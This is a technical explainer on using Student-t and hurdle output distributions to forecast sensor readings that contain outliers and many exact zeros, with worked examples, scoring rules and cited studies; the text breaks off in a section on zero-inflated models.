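# Student-t and hurdle output distributions for forecasting sensor data with outliers and many zeros

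## Why do outliers and exact zeros cause trouble for a Gaussian forecast?

Probabilistic forecasting predicts a probability distribution for a future quantity instead of a single number. Sensor operators use it because they act on the uncertainty as well as the best guess, for example when setting an alarm limit for a cold store or spare capacity for a server cluster. Most probabilistic forecasting models fix a family of distributions in advance, traditionally the Gaussian (or normal) distribution, the symmetric bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A Gaussian fits sensor data badly because some readings lie so far from the rest that it gives them almost no probability, and many readings are exactly zero, a value to which it gives no probability at all. The usual replacements are the Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails, and the hurdle model, which separately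 forecasts whether the reading is zero and, if not, how large it is.

### One sensor, one forecast

Suppose a thermometer in a cold store reports once a minute, and a model uses the last few hours of readings to forecast the next one as a Gaussian with mean 4.0 °C and standard deviation 0.5 °C. The probability distribution that a model forecasts for a future reading is called the predictive distribution. Its cumulative distribution function F(z) is the probability that the reading is at most z, and the probability of any interval can be calculated from it. In this forecast, 90% of the probability lies between 3.18 and 4.82 °C.

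In a neural network forecaster, a backbone turns the past readings into a feature vector h, and an output head, the last layer, turns h into the parameters of the distribution. For a Gaussian, the head computes μ = a·h + b and σ = softplus(c·h + d), where softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ) keeps σ positive. Switching to another distribution family changes little beyond the head and the training loss. *Heads, Not Backbones* (2026) compares several heads on the same backbone for financial returns, and they differ only in their output parameters and training loss. The head can also be more complex. In *High-resolution Calibrated Probabilistic Hourly Precipitation from a Deterministic Forecast* (2026), the last layer outputs six numbers, which set the probability of a dry hour and a mixture of two gamma distributions, one for light rain and one for heavy rain.

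Training usually minimises the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the reading that occurred. For a Gaussian it is

−log f(y) = ½ log(2π) + log σ + (y − μ)² / (2σ²).

An optimiser adjusts the network's weights to lower the average of this quantity over many past readings. The term log σ favours a narrow forecast, while the last term penalises misses measured in units of σ. The slope of the loss with respect to μ is −(y − μ)/σ², so for the same σ, a miss of 20 pulls on the mean twenty times as hard as a miss of 1, which causes much of the trouble with outliers.

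### How to score a forecast

Forecasters also use this quantity to evaluate finished forecasts and call it the log score; lower is better. If the cold store's next reading is 4.6 °C, the log score is 0.95. If somebody leaves the door open and the reading is 9 °C, the log score is 50.2, because the score grows with the square of the reading's distance from the forecast mean.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grows more gently. It is the integral of the squared gap between F and a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the reading y:

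CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term of the second form is the average distance from the forecast to the reading. On its own it would reward a forecaster for piling all the probability onto one point, the median, and the second term removes that incentive. The result is in the units of the sensor. For the reading of 4.6 °C it is 0.656 − 0.282 = 0.374 °C; for 9 °C it is about 4.72 °C, close to the plain error of 5 °C.

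The log score and the CRPS are both proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best score on average by reporting the true distribution. *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules* (Jordan, Krüger and Lerch, 2018) compares the two scores at single readings, using a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 1.5 as the forecast. The log score is lowest at the mode and rises steeply as the reading nears zero, whereas the CRPS is lowest at the median and rises slowly on both sides. At a reading of exactly zero, the log score is infinite and the CRPS is 1.875.

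Scores rank competing forecasts, while calibration is how well a forecast's probabilities agree with observed frequencies. Over many forecasts, for example, the 90% intervals should contain about 90% of the readings. The share they do contain is their coverage. Sharpness is how narrow the predictive distribution is. A temperature forecast that repeats last year's overall distribution every minute may be well calibrated, but it is not sharp enough to be useful for running a cold store.

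### What sensors record

Computer systems produce some of the most awkward series. *This Time is Different* (Cohen, Khwaja et al., 2025) introduces BOOM, a benchmark built from the internal monitoring data of Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software. It holds about 350 million readings in 2,807 series, with a median of 60 parallel channels per series and sampling intervals from ten seconds to a day. The channels track measurements such as request rates, memory use, query latency and failed logins. Compared with general-purpose forecasting benchmarks, the BOOM series have longer constant stretches, stronger skew from bursts and rare extreme events, and less regular cycles. *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri et al., 2026) also reports request rates from tens to millions per second.

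The flat stretches can make a standard error measure impossible to compute. Benchmarks often divide a model's error by that of a "seasonal naive" forecast, which repeats the value from one cycle earlier. In a small subset of the BOOM series, some stretch is so flat that the naive forecast has zero error, so the division is impossible. Cohen and colleagues score these series separately, using the undivided absolute error and CRPS. BOOM also has a drawback for studying zeros. Its values are normalised, which removes the absolute scale (*TelecomTS*, 2025). If the normalisation shifts a series as well as rescaling it, an idle server's zeros become some other repeated number.

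In hourly step counts from All of Us, a large American health research programme, *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026) reports a mean of 304 steps, a median of 40, and no steps in 33.2% of hours, even after filtering for wear time. Hourly rainfall has a large mass at zero for the dry hours and a skewed distribution of positive amounts, according to *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026). *MZ-Rain* (2026) adds that the variance of hourly rainfall is not constant. Solar panels also produce zeros at night, but the time of day predicts those with certainty, whereas a forecast can only give the probability that an hour will be dry.

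### Outliers

Some outliers are faults. In *OpenMHC*, a large open collection of phone and watch data, Schuetz, Bai and colleagues (2026) discard heart rates outside 40 to 200 beats per minute and step rates above five per second because the human body doesn't produce them. Faults can also consist of readings that look normal individually. The Fitbit heart-rate data in *TILES-2018, a longitudinal physiologic and behavioral data set of hospital workers* (2020) contain strings of one repeated value, usually 70 beats per minute, that sometimes last up to 20 hours. A threshold on the value can't catch these faults because the error is in how long the value repeats.

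Other outliers are real but rare events, such as a burst of failed requests, and a forecast should allow for them. Cleaning rules do not always distinguish them from faults. *Precision Physical Activity Prescription via Reinforcement Learning for Functional Actions* (2026) first treats days with fewer than 100 or more than 50,000 steps as implausible, then also sets every day above 22,300 steps to missing. The second rule probably removes some long hikes. That may be harmless in a study of typical activity, but a forecasting model trained on the remaining data would have no examples of days above that limit.

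A third source is volatility that changes over time. Suppose a sensor's noise has standard deviation 1 for half of the readings and 3 for the other half. Pooled together, the readings have variance (1 + 9)/2 = 5 and tails heavier than a Gaussian's, although each half is exactly Gaussian. If the model can infer the current noise level from recent readings, a Gaussian head is enough, because it can output σ = 1 or σ = 3 as required. BOOM seems to contain series of this kind. Cohen and colleagues compute a standard test statistic for changing volatility and find two groups of series, one with values near zero. They interpret low values as a sign of changing volatility, but high values are the sign of it, so the noise level more likely changes in the group with high values.

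Isolated spikes are a different matter, and a small calculation shows why. Let 99% of readings be standard normal and let the other 1% sit at +20 or −20 with equal chance and no warning. The best the model can do with a Gaussian is to choose one μ and one σ. By symmetry μ = 0. The variance of the mixture is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 400 = 4.99, and the average loss, apart from a constant, is log σ + 4.99/(2σ²). This is smallest at σ² = 4.99, so the fitted standard deviation is 2.23 where 99% of the readings have a standard deviation of 1. (The changing-volatility sensor gave √5 = 2.24. The fitted bell curves are almost identical and the data have little in common.)

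The fitted Gaussian is too wide for ordinary readings and too narrow for spikes. Its 50% interval, ±1.51, contains 86% of the readings, and its 90% interval contains 99%. Its 99.9% interval, ±7.35, still contains only 99%, and it gives a probability of about 3 in 10¹⁹ to readings at least as extreme as 20, which occur once in a hundred. Likelihood training produces this fit because it has a better average log score (lower is better) than the standard normal that correctly describes the ordinary readings, 2.22 compared with 3.41. The average score for ordinary readings rises from 1.42 to 1.82, but the score for each spike falls from 201 to 42. Telemetry spikes mostly point upwards, which also shifts the mean. If every spike is at +20, the fitted mean is 0.2, above the centre of the ordinary readings.

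Experimental results are consistent with the direction of this effect. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) trained different output heads on the features of pretrained forecasting networks and found that the Gaussian heads were consistently under-confident, meaning their predictive distributions were too wide for the data. An inflated σ would produce this, but so could other causes. Training can also fail. Cohen and colleagues first considered a mixture of Gaussians, which can in principle approximate any density, but found that the extreme outliers and skew in their data made it numerically unstable.

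### Exact zeros

A Gaussian is continuous, so it assigns zero probability to any single value, including exactly zero. The forecast therefore gives no probability to a dry hour or an hour without steps, however often one occurs. The same is true of every purely continuous distribution, including the Student-t. The step-count simulator in *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* is far more flexible than a Gaussian and follows the long upper tail of the real counts, but its main error is in the spike at exactly zero.

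The table uses hourly step counts from that work, for All of Us and for successive trials of HeartSteps, a programme that sends walking suggestions to participants' phones. The last column is calculated from the mean and standard deviation, which a Gaussian fitted by maximum likelihood reproduces.

| Data | Hours with zero steps | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Gaussian probability of a negative count |
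|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Us | 33.2% | 304 | 40 | 670 | 32.5% |
| HeartSteps v2/v3 | 42.2% | 329 | 21 | 715 | 32.3% |
| HeartSteps v4 | 11.5% | 350 | 129 | 628 | 28.9% |

About a third of the forecast probability goes to negative step counts, which cannot happen. Steps come in whole numbers, so the Gaussian's probability of zero steps can be taken as the probability it gives to the interval from −0.5 to 0.5. For All of Us that is 0.05%, whereas 33.2% of observed hours had zero steps. A real forecasting model would do better than these pooled figures because it can use the time of day and whether the wearer has just been walking. But in quiet hours its mean is close to zero, so nearly half of its forecast probability falls on negative counts.

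The log score hides part of the problem because it uses density, not probability. After a long run of zeros, the model can set μ = 0 and shrink σ, which raises the density at zero, 0.399/σ, without limit. With σ = 0.01, each further zero gets a log score of −3.69, which looks excellent because lower is better. But a reading of 1 is then a hundred standard deviations from the mean and gets a score of 4,996. In a related defect, one component of a mixture trained by likelihood can collapse onto a few points, which Cohen and colleagues mention as a reason for adding a second loss.

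The right way to model a zero depends on its cause. If nothing happened, the zero is a true reading and the forecast needs to give it a probability. If something happened below the detection limit, the zero stands for a range of small values, and a censored model suits it better. *Scalable non-separable spatio-temporal Gaussian process models for large-scale short-term weather prediction* (2026) uses a censored model for rain, in which a hidden Gaussian variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ gives a dry reading whenever it falls below zero. The probability of a dry hour is therefore Φ(−μ/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If μ is half a standard deviation below zero, this probability is 69%.

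A zero from a wearable may mean only that nobody was wearing it. Qin, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error and Zero Inflation in Functional Covariates*, write the probability of a zero as the sum of two parts: the device was not worn, or it was worn and measured zero. If the measurement is continuous, the second part vanishes and nearly every zero means the device was not worn. If it is a count, both parts contribute and the reading alone cannot separate them. The wristband in the HeartSteps data behind *Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data* (2024) recorded only positive counts, so its data do not distinguish sitting still from not wearing the device. Analysts use rules of thumb based on the length of the gap. *Multiple Imputation Approaches for Epoch-level Accelerometer data in Trials* (2023) counts a run of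 zeros of one to five hours as non-wear if there is strong movement in the two minutes before or after it, and a run of five to fifteen hours as sleep. Qin and colleagues list published cut-offs for non-wear from 20 to 60 minutes, and note that the choice substantially changes the estimate of sedentary time.

Finally, software adds some of the zeros. In BOOM, Cohen and colleagues fill gaps in count metrics with zeros, assuming that missing data means inactivity, and interpolate the gaps in other metrics. Schuetz and colleagues store an hour without data as a zero with a flag that marks it as missing. A pipeline that loses the flag will train the model on inactivity that nobody observed. Even a correctly modelled share of zeros may not carry over from one deployment to the next. The share fell from 42.2% to 11.5% between the HeartSteps trials in the table, which fits a change in when people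 wore the tracker. A model that had learned the old share would have predicted too many zeros from the first day.

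## How does a Student-t distribution deal with outliers?

The Student-t distribution ("Student" was the pen name of the statistician William Gosset) is a symmetric bell curve with a location μ, a scale σ and a third parameter ν, the degrees of freedom, which controls how heavy the tails are. Let z = (y − μ)/σ be the distance of a reading from the location, in units of the scale. The density is

f(y) = Γ((ν+1)/2) / (Γ(ν/2) √(πν) σ) × (1 + z²/ν)^(−(ν+1)/2),

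where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. Far from the centre this density falls like a power of the distance, |z|^−(ν+1), whereas a Gaussian falls like exp(−z²/2), which is much faster. If the cold-store forecast from the previous section is a Student-t with μ = 4.0 °C, σ = 0.5 °C and ν = 4, the open-door reading of 9 °C gets a log score of 8.4 instead of 50.2. The ordinary reading of 4.6 °C gets 1.06 instead of 0.95, a small price for the heavier tails.

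### A Gaussian with a random noise level

The same density arises if every reading is Gaussian but the noise level changes at random from one reading to the next. Let the variance of a reading be σ²/λ, and draw the precision λ afresh each time from a gamma distribution with shape ν/2 and rate ν/2. Such a λ has mean 1 and variance 2/ν, so a small ν makes the noise level vary a lot. With ν = 4, the noise has a standard deviation above 2σ for about 9% of readings and above 3σ for about 2%. The density of y is the Gaussian density averaged over λ:

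f(y) = ∫ √(λ/2π)/σ × exp(−λz²/2) × (ν/2)^(ν/2)/Γ(ν/2) × λ^(ν/2−1) exp(−νλ/2) dλ.

Everything that contains λ combines into λ^((ν+1)/2−1) exp(−λ(ν+z²)/2), which integrates to Γ((ν+1)/2) × (2/(ν+z²))^((ν+1)/2). Multiplying by the remaining constants gives the Student-t density.

The integrand also shows what a reading implies about its own noise level. Given z, the precision λ has a gamma distribution with shape (ν+1)/2 and rate (ν+z²)/2, so its mean is

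w = (ν+1)/(ν+z²).

At ν = 4, a reading 5σ from μ has w = 5/29 ≈ 0.17, which corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of 2.4σ. The model therefore attributes an outlier mostly to unusually high noise at that time step and only slightly to an error in μ.

Statisticians use w as a weight. Briegel and Tresp replaced the Gaussian noise in nonlinear regression with Student-t noise and fitted the model with the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternates between computing the weights and refitting the parameters with them. For example, six cold-store readings of 3.6, 3.9, 4.0, 4.2, 4.3 and 9.0 °C have a mean of 4.83 °C, which is higher than five of the six. With ν = 4 and σ held at 0.5 °C, the weighted average settles at 4.05 °C, because the last reading has a weight of 0.05 and the others have weights above 1.

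In a Student-t distribution, λ is drawn independently for each reading, so past readings don't help predict it. For the changing-volatility sensor in the previous section, by contrast, recent readings can reveal the current noise level. A good backbone should predict as much of the noise level as it can through σ and leave the heavy tails to cover the rest.

### How hard an outlier pulls

Leaving out the terms that depend only on ν, the negative log-likelihood is log σ + ((ν+1)/2) log(1 + z²/ν). Its slope with respect to μ, with the sign reversed, is the pull of a reading on the location. In units of 1/σ the pull is

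(ν+1)z/(ν+z²),

which is the weight w times z, the Gaussian pull. It grows with distance up to z = √ν, where it reaches (ν+1)/(2√ν), and then falls back towards zero. The table compares the two distributions at ν = 4 with both scales set to 1.

| Distance z | Gaussian pull | Student-t pull | Gaussian log score | Student-t log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
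| 5 | 5 | 0.86 | 13.4 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.48 | 50.9 | 9.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.25 | 200.9 | 12.5 |

A spike of 20 pulls on the Student-t location only a quarter as hard as a reading at distance 1 does. The scale is also partly protected, because the slope of the loss with respect to σ is ν(1 − z²)/(ν + z²), again in units of 1/σ. A reading therefore pushes σ upwards with a force of at most ν, however far away it lies. For a Gaussian the force is z² − 1, which has no upper limit. This stability makes the Student-t attractive for telemetry. Cohen and colleagues switched to a mixture of Student-t distributions for their forecasting model Toto after the Gaussian mixture proved unstable.

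The weak pull of distant readings can make training harder. Beyond z = √ν the loss is concave, so the total loss can have several minima. If half of a sensor's readings lie near 0 and half near 20, and σ stays at 1, the loss has one minimum near each level, and an optimiser that starts near 0 will stay there. The gradient for μ is also small when a network's initial predictions are far from all its data. With ν = 4 and σ = 0.7, a reading of 300 pulls on a location of zero about a hundred times more weakly than a reading of 1 does. σ must then grow before μ can move far, and normalising the inputs and targets avoids most of this delay.

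### How heavy the tails can get

As ν grows, (1 + z²/ν)^(−(ν+1)/2) approaches exp(−z²/2), so the distribution approaches a Gaussian. As ν decreases, fewer moments are finite. The density falls like |z|^−(ν+1) for large |z|, so the average of |z|^k is finite only if k is smaller than ν. The variance is finite only for ν above 2, where it equals σ²ν/(ν−2), and the mean exists only for ν above 1. At ν = 1 the distribution is the Cauchy distribution, whose sample average does not converge as more readings are added.

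The usual CRPS formula for a Student-t also fails when ν is 1 or less, because the second form of the CRPS, E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|, becomes infinity minus infinity. The integral form is still finite for ν above ½, but few forecasters would want a predictive distribution without a mean.

### What the network outputs

A Student-t head needs three raw outputs per reading, compared with two for a Gaussian head. Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025), in *Probabilistic Neural Networks (PNNs) with t-Distributed Outputs*, uses the first directly as μ, takes the exponential of the second for σ, and sets ν to the softplus of the third plus 1. The added 1 ensures that the mean exists, so μ can serve as the point forecast, but the variance may not exist.

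*Physics-Informed Condition Monitoring of SiC Power Modules* (Scarpa, Kusmenko et al., 2026) sets stricter limits in a network that estimates the fraction of life used by a power module from an electric car's inverter, from 0 (new) to 1 (failure). The network adds 2 to the softplus for ν, which keeps the variance finite, and 0.02 to the softplus for σ. The floor on σ stops the network from raising the likelihood without limit by shrinking σ, as a Gaussian head can during a run of zeros. With raw outputs of zero, the head gives ν = 2.7 and σ = 0.71, so the forecast is wide and heavy-tailed before training.

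The standard deviation of a Student-t is σ√(ν/(ν−2)), which is 1.12 times the scale σ at ν = 10 and 1.41 times at ν = 4. At ν = 2.1, which a floor of 2 allows, it is 4.6 times σ. Labelling μ ± σ as one standard deviation therefore understates the spread. A 90% interval also needs the Student-t's own quantile, which is 2.13 at ν = 4, instead of the Gaussian's 1.645. With ν = 4, the cold-store interval runs from 2.93 to 5.07 °C, compared with 3.18 to 4.82 °C for a Gaussian with the same σ. The Gaussian interval is narrower at equal σ, but if both distributions had a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the Student-t's σ would be 0.35 °C and its 90% interval would be slightly narrower than the Gaussian's.

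### Why ν is hard to learn

In the earlier example of a sensor with isolated spikes, 99% of readings are standard normal and 1% sit at +20 or −20. For each of several fixed values of ν, the table gives the σ that minimises the average log score and the resulting scores.

| ν | Best σ | Score for ordinary readings | Score for spikes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.49 | 9.6 | 1.57 |
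| 3 | 0.82 | 1.46 | 11.4 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 1.45 | 13.1 | 1.56 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 1.43 | 21.6 | 1.63 |
| Gaussian | 2.23 | 1.82 | 41.8 | 2.22 |

All of these Student-t fits are far better than the Gaussian, and on ordinary readings they come close to the true distribution's score of 1.42. The average score is nearly the same for ν = 2, 3 and 4 because σ adjusts to compensate. A smaller σ with a smaller ν gives nearly the same curve over most of the data as a larger σ with a larger ν, so only the rare readings in the tails can distinguish them.

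*Robust Regression with Student's T* (Ng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the expected information matrix for μ, σ and ν, which determines how precisely each can be estimated from a large sample. The estimate of μ is independent of the other two, but the estimates of σ and ν are correlated, with a correlation of 0.66 at ν = 4. The matrix also implies a standard error for ν of about 16.6/√n after n readings at ν = 4, or ±0.5 with 1,000 readings. At ν = 10 the standard error is about 90/√n, or ±2.8 with 1,000 readings.

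The errors can be larger in practice. Ng and colleagues simulated regressions with 300 observations and a true ν of 2. The typical error of the maximum-likelihood estimate of ν was about 0.34 with up to 20 regression coefficients and 1.45 with 60, where the likelihood was also flat or numerically unstable near its optimum. An adjusted likelihood, which corrects for uncertainty in the other parameters, reduced the error from 1.45 to 0.58. With only 100 observations and 60 coefficients, the optimiser failed in two thirds of the runs.

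Fernández and Steel (1997), in *Multivariate Student-t Regression Models*, point out that the likelihood has no maximum when ν is unrestricted, because it grows without limit at the edge of the parameter space. If μ equals one of n distinct readings and σ shrinks toward zero, the density at that reading grows like 1/σ, while the density at each of the others shrinks only like σ^ν. The product therefore goes to infinity if ν is below 1/(n−1). A floor of 1 or 2 on ν prevents this for distinct readings, but identical readings widen the range of ν where it happens. Fernández and Steel (1998), in *On the Dangers of Modelling Through Continuous Distributions*, show that a single repeated value can rule out the usual Bayesian inference when ν is unrestricted, which matters for sensors that keep recording zeros.

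### Fix ν or learn it?

The simplest remedy is to choose ν in advance. Taylor's *Modelling the error distribution* recommends estimating ν in large samples and fixing it in small ones. Ng and colleagues report the same advice from Lange, Little and Taylor, whose 1989 paper gave the Student-t model its general maximum-likelihood form. According to Hjort's *The exact amount of t-ness that the normal model can tolerate* (2026), Lange, Little and Taylor found that ν = 4 works well.

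Hjort also calculates when adding the third parameter, ν, improves the estimates. If the data truly follow a Student-t with ν of at least 1.458√n, the Gaussian model gives more precise estimates than the correct model, because the error from estimating ν outweighs the bias from ignoring the tails. The threshold is about 15 degrees of freedom for 100 readings and 146 for 10,000. The result holds for large samples and for quantities that depend on the spread, such as quantiles. For the mean alone, the two models are about equally precise. A month of minute-by-minute data with visible outliers is more than enough to justify the Student-t.

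Fixing ν also makes the fit more robust. Lucas, in *Robustness Properties of the Student t Based Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, proves that when ν is fixed, a single outlier can have only a limited effect on μ and σ. When ν is estimated, the effect on μ stays limited (for symmetric noise), but the effects on σ and ν grow without bound as the outlier moves away. They grow only logarithmically, though, and simulations suggest that this rarely matters. Lucas drew 400 samples of 25 readings from each of several distributions and measured how much the estimates of μ varied:

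| True distribution | Sample mean | Student-t, ν fixed at 5 | Student-t, ν estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.205 | 0.213 | 0.209 |
| Student-t with ν = 3 | 0.340 | 0.251 | 0.258 |
| 90% narrow Gaussian, 10% wide Gaussian | 0.206 | 0.081 | 0.079 |

The heavy tails barely increased the variation when the data were Gaussian and cut it by more than half when one reading in ten came from a much wider distribution. Estimating ν worked about as well as fixing it, but the estimates of ν were poor. When the true ν was 3, the median estimate was 3.8 but the average was 169, because some samples of 25 looked Gaussian. When one reading in ten came from the wider distribution, the median estimate was 1.7, although the other nine came from a Gaussian. A low learned ν is therefore a sign of outliers but a poor guide to the shape of the ordinary noise.

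Neural networks have far more data than this, but they usually output a separate ν for every forecast. Each forecast has only one reading to compare with, so the network has to learn ν from moments with similar features, and there may be few of those. In the power-module study the learned ν stayed low, with medians between 5.0 and 6.6 across three versions of the model and no value of 10 or more in the validation data. A sensible compromise is to learn one ν per sensor and let only μ and σ vary with time.

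### Skewed data

Lucas's argument that outliers have a limited effect on μ assumes symmetric noise. Much sensor data is skewed, and there the Student-t location estimates something other than the mean. Lucas works out the case of an exponential distribution shifted to have mean zero. Rescaling this example to response times with a mean of 200 ms gives a median of 139 ms and, for ν = 5, a Student-t location of 149 ms. Because the fitted curve is symmetric, it puts about 16% of its probability on negative response times.

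Lowering ν doesn't help when outliers fall mostly on one side, because it makes both tails heavier. One remedy is a skewed Student-t distribution, which Fernández and Steel use in a regression model with separate parameters for skewness and tail weight. A common way to skew the distribution is to stretch the right half of the curve by a factor γ and compress the left half by the same factor. With γ = 1.5, 69% of the probability lies to the right of the peak. Another remedy is to model the logarithm of the reading, provided that the reading is never zero.

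### When discounting is a mistake

A Student-t likelihood depends on how far a reading is from the forecast, not on what caused it, so a real extreme gets the same low weight as an equally distant fault. Operators want faults to have low weight. A radio glitch that turns 4 °C into 85 °C contains no information about the cold store, and moving the forecast towards 85 °C makes it worse.

When outliers are real events, whether a Student-t is suitable depends on how the operator uses the forecast. Suppose the spikes in the earlier example are all at +20. The fitted Gaussian then matches the true mean of 0.2, whereas a Student-t with ν = 4 has its location at about 0.003. The Student-t location is a better forecast of the typical next reading, but it gives totals that are far too low. Over 1,000 readings it gives a sum of about 3, while the expected sum is 200. Totals matter for energy use, rainfall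 and network traffic, and rare large readings contribute a great deal to them.

The tails do not make up for this. With spikes on both sides and ν = 4, the fitted Student-t gives readings at least as extreme as 20 a probability of about 2 in 100,000, which is far more than the fitted Gaussian gives them but still far below their true share of 1%. A smooth tail cannot represent a separate cluster of events. If the spikes follow a pattern, such as a nightly backup, it is better to give the network an input that predicts them.

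In the power modules, outliers occur when bond wires lift off the chip and the voltage across the module jumps. These jumps reflect real damage, and 19 of the 24 modules had at least one. Scarpa and colleagues chose the Student-t partly so that these moments would not dominate training. That is reasonable because they forecast the share of life used, which rises steadily with each heating cycle even when a wire lifts off. The jump appears only in one of the inputs. If they used the Student-t to forecast the voltage instead, it would discount the readings that matter most, because a module counts as failed once its voltage has risen by 5%.

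## How does a hurdle model deal with excess zeros?

A hurdle model forecasts zeros separately from the other readings. A sensor with many exact zeros needs this or a similar approach. The Student-t distribution handles outliers well, but it handles repeated zeros worse than a Gaussian does.

### How zeros break a Student-t

Suppose a share p of a sensor's readings is exactly zero, and a Student-t has its location at zero. Its density at zero is proportional to 1/σ, so each zero adds −log σ to the log-likelihood. For a non-zero reading y and a very small σ, the term 1 + y²/(νσ²) is close to y²/(νσ²), so the density is proportional to σ^ν and the reading adds ν log σ. Apart from a constant, the average log-likelihood is therefore

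−p log σ + (1 − p) ν log σ = [p − (1 − p)ν] × (−log σ).

As σ shrinks towards zero, −log σ goes to infinity, and the Student-t likelihood grows without limit if the share of zeros, p, exceeds ν/(1+ν). This threshold is 80% at ν = 4, 67% at ν = 2 and 50% at ν = 1. A Gaussian likelihood stays bounded unless every reading is zero, because each non-zero reading lowers the log-likelihood by y²/(2σ²), which grows faster than −log σ. A Student-t can treat the non-zero readings as outliers, with only a small penalty.

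The table shows the average log score at ν = 4 with the location at zero, if every non-zero reading equals 1.

| Scale σ | 70% zeros | 90% zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 1.04 |
| 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 1.12 | −0.51 |
| 0.01 | 2.24 | −1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.39 | −2.82 |

With 70% zeros, the best scale σ is about 0.35, which is far too narrow for readings of 1. With 90% zeros, there is no best scale, because each tenfold cut in σ improves the score by about 1.15.

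Laus and Steidl (2018) prove a general version of the limit in *Multivariate Myriad Filters based on Parameter Estimation of the Student-t Distribution*. For readings in d dimensions with a known location, the likelihood can have a finite optimum only if no k-dimensional subspace contains more than a fraction (ν+k)/(ν+d) of the readings. For k = 0 and d = 1, this fraction is ν/(1+ν). They assume that no reading is exactly zero, but the proof does not need this assumption.

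Learning ν makes the problem worse, since the optimiser can lower ν until the limit falls below the share of zeros. A floor of 2 on ν prevents this only in series with fewer than two thirds zeros. The problem can also occur in data without zeros, because a regression that passes exactly through several readings gives them residuals of zero. *Distributions generated by perturbation of symmetry* (2009) cites a standard data set from a chemical plant in which the critical ν is 8/13, the value the formula gives for an exact fit to 8 of 21 readings.

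A neural forecaster's Student-t head can collapse onto zero when zeros make up a large enough share of the moments with nearly the same features. The step counts from All of Us had 33.2% zeros overall, but the share at three in the morning must be much higher, so the head can collapse there. A floor on σ keeps the likelihood from diverging, but the floor then sets the width of the forecast. The Student-t's log score also isn't comparable with that of a forecast that gives zero a probability, because the Student-t's score comes from a density. At σ = 0.001, a zero gets a log score of −5.9 from the Student-t and 0.11 from a forecast that gives zero a probability of 90%.

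### The hurdle and its two losses

Let π be the probability that the reading is not zero, and let G be the distribution of a non-zero reading, with density g. For a sensor that never reads below zero, the predictive distribution function is

F(y) = 1 − π + πG(y) for y ≥ 0,

and zero for negative y. The name, as *Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* (2026) explains it, comes from the idea that a count has to clear the zeros, like a hurdle, to reach the positive values.

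The economist John Cragg proposed the hurdle model in *Some Statistical Models for Limited Dependent Variables* (1971). The paper examined several models for variables with a real chance of being exactly zero and applied them to the demand for durable goods. In the hurdle version, a probit model (a regression for yes/no outcomes) predicts whether a household buys anything, and a normal model describes how much it spends if it does. John Mullahy extended the idea to counts in 1986.

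Write o = 1 if the reading is not zero and o = 0 if it is. The negative log-likelihood is

−[o log π + (1 − o) log(1 − π)] − o log g(y).

The first term is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for a yes/no classifier. The second is the density loss of G, summed over only the non-zero readings. No parameter appears in both terms, so zeros affect only π and cannot make G collapse, however many there are. The classifier is also robust to outliers. If the network computes π as the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−a)) of a raw output a, the slope of the loss with respect to a is π − o, which lies between −1 and 1 however large the reading is.

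A forecaster can train the two parts of a hurdle model separately or on a shared backbone, as *Switch-Hurdle* (2026) does for retail demand. The head of that model turns one feature vector into three numbers: the probability of a sale and two parameters for the size of the sale. With a shared backbone, the two losses can't be minimized fully independently, because both affect the same features.

Suppose a rain gauge has a probability π = 0.3 of recording rain in a given hour, and the amount in wet hours follows a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 1.5 mm. A dry hour gets a log score of −log 0.7 = 0.36. An hour with 3 mm of rain gets 1.20 for the classifier and 1.71 for the density, 2.92 in total. If the wet-hour distribution G has mean m and variance v, the whole forecast has mean πm and variance πv + π(1 − π)m². In this example, the mean is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 mm and the variance is 1.35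 + 1.89 = 3.24 mm². More than half of the variance comes from uncertainty about whether it will rain.

The quantile function follows from inverting F:

q(p) = 0 if p ≤ 1 − π, and q(p) = G⁻¹((p − 1 + π)/π) otherwise.

The median of this rain forecast is zero, and the mean is 0.9 mm. An operator should use the median for the most typical hour and the mean for the expected total. The forecast's 90% quantile is 3.4 mm (the 66.7% quantile of the gamma distribution), and its 99% quantile is 7.8 mm. For a sensor that can also read below zero, such as a meter on a battery that charges and discharges, G covers both positive and negative values, and F(y) = πG(y) + (1 − π)1{y ≥ 0}.

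We can also use the same formula to learn about G from published summaries. In the All of Us data, 33.2% of hours have no steps and the overall median is 40, so (0.5 − 0.332)/0.668 ≈ 25% of the non-zero hours have 40 steps or fewer.

A hurdle model fits G only to the non-zero readings, which may be few. Pitkin, Manolopoulou and Ross (2018), in *Bayesian Hierarchical Modelling of Sparse Count Processes in Retail Analytics*, had 364 days of training data on sales of 17 tablet computers, and three of the tablets sold on only one day. They used a hierarchical model, which pulls the parameters of each product towards those of the others. Training a forecasting network on many sensors at once has a similar benefit. For a single sensor that records an event twice a year, the estimate of G will be little more than a guess.

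### Other models for zeros

In 1992 Diane Lambert proposed the zero-inflated Poisson model for defects in manufacturing. It draws a count from a Poisson distribution with mean λ and then, with probability ω, replaces it with a zero:

P(0) = ω + (1 − ω)e^(−λ), and P(k) = (1 − ω)λᵏe^(−λ)/k! for k ≥ 1.

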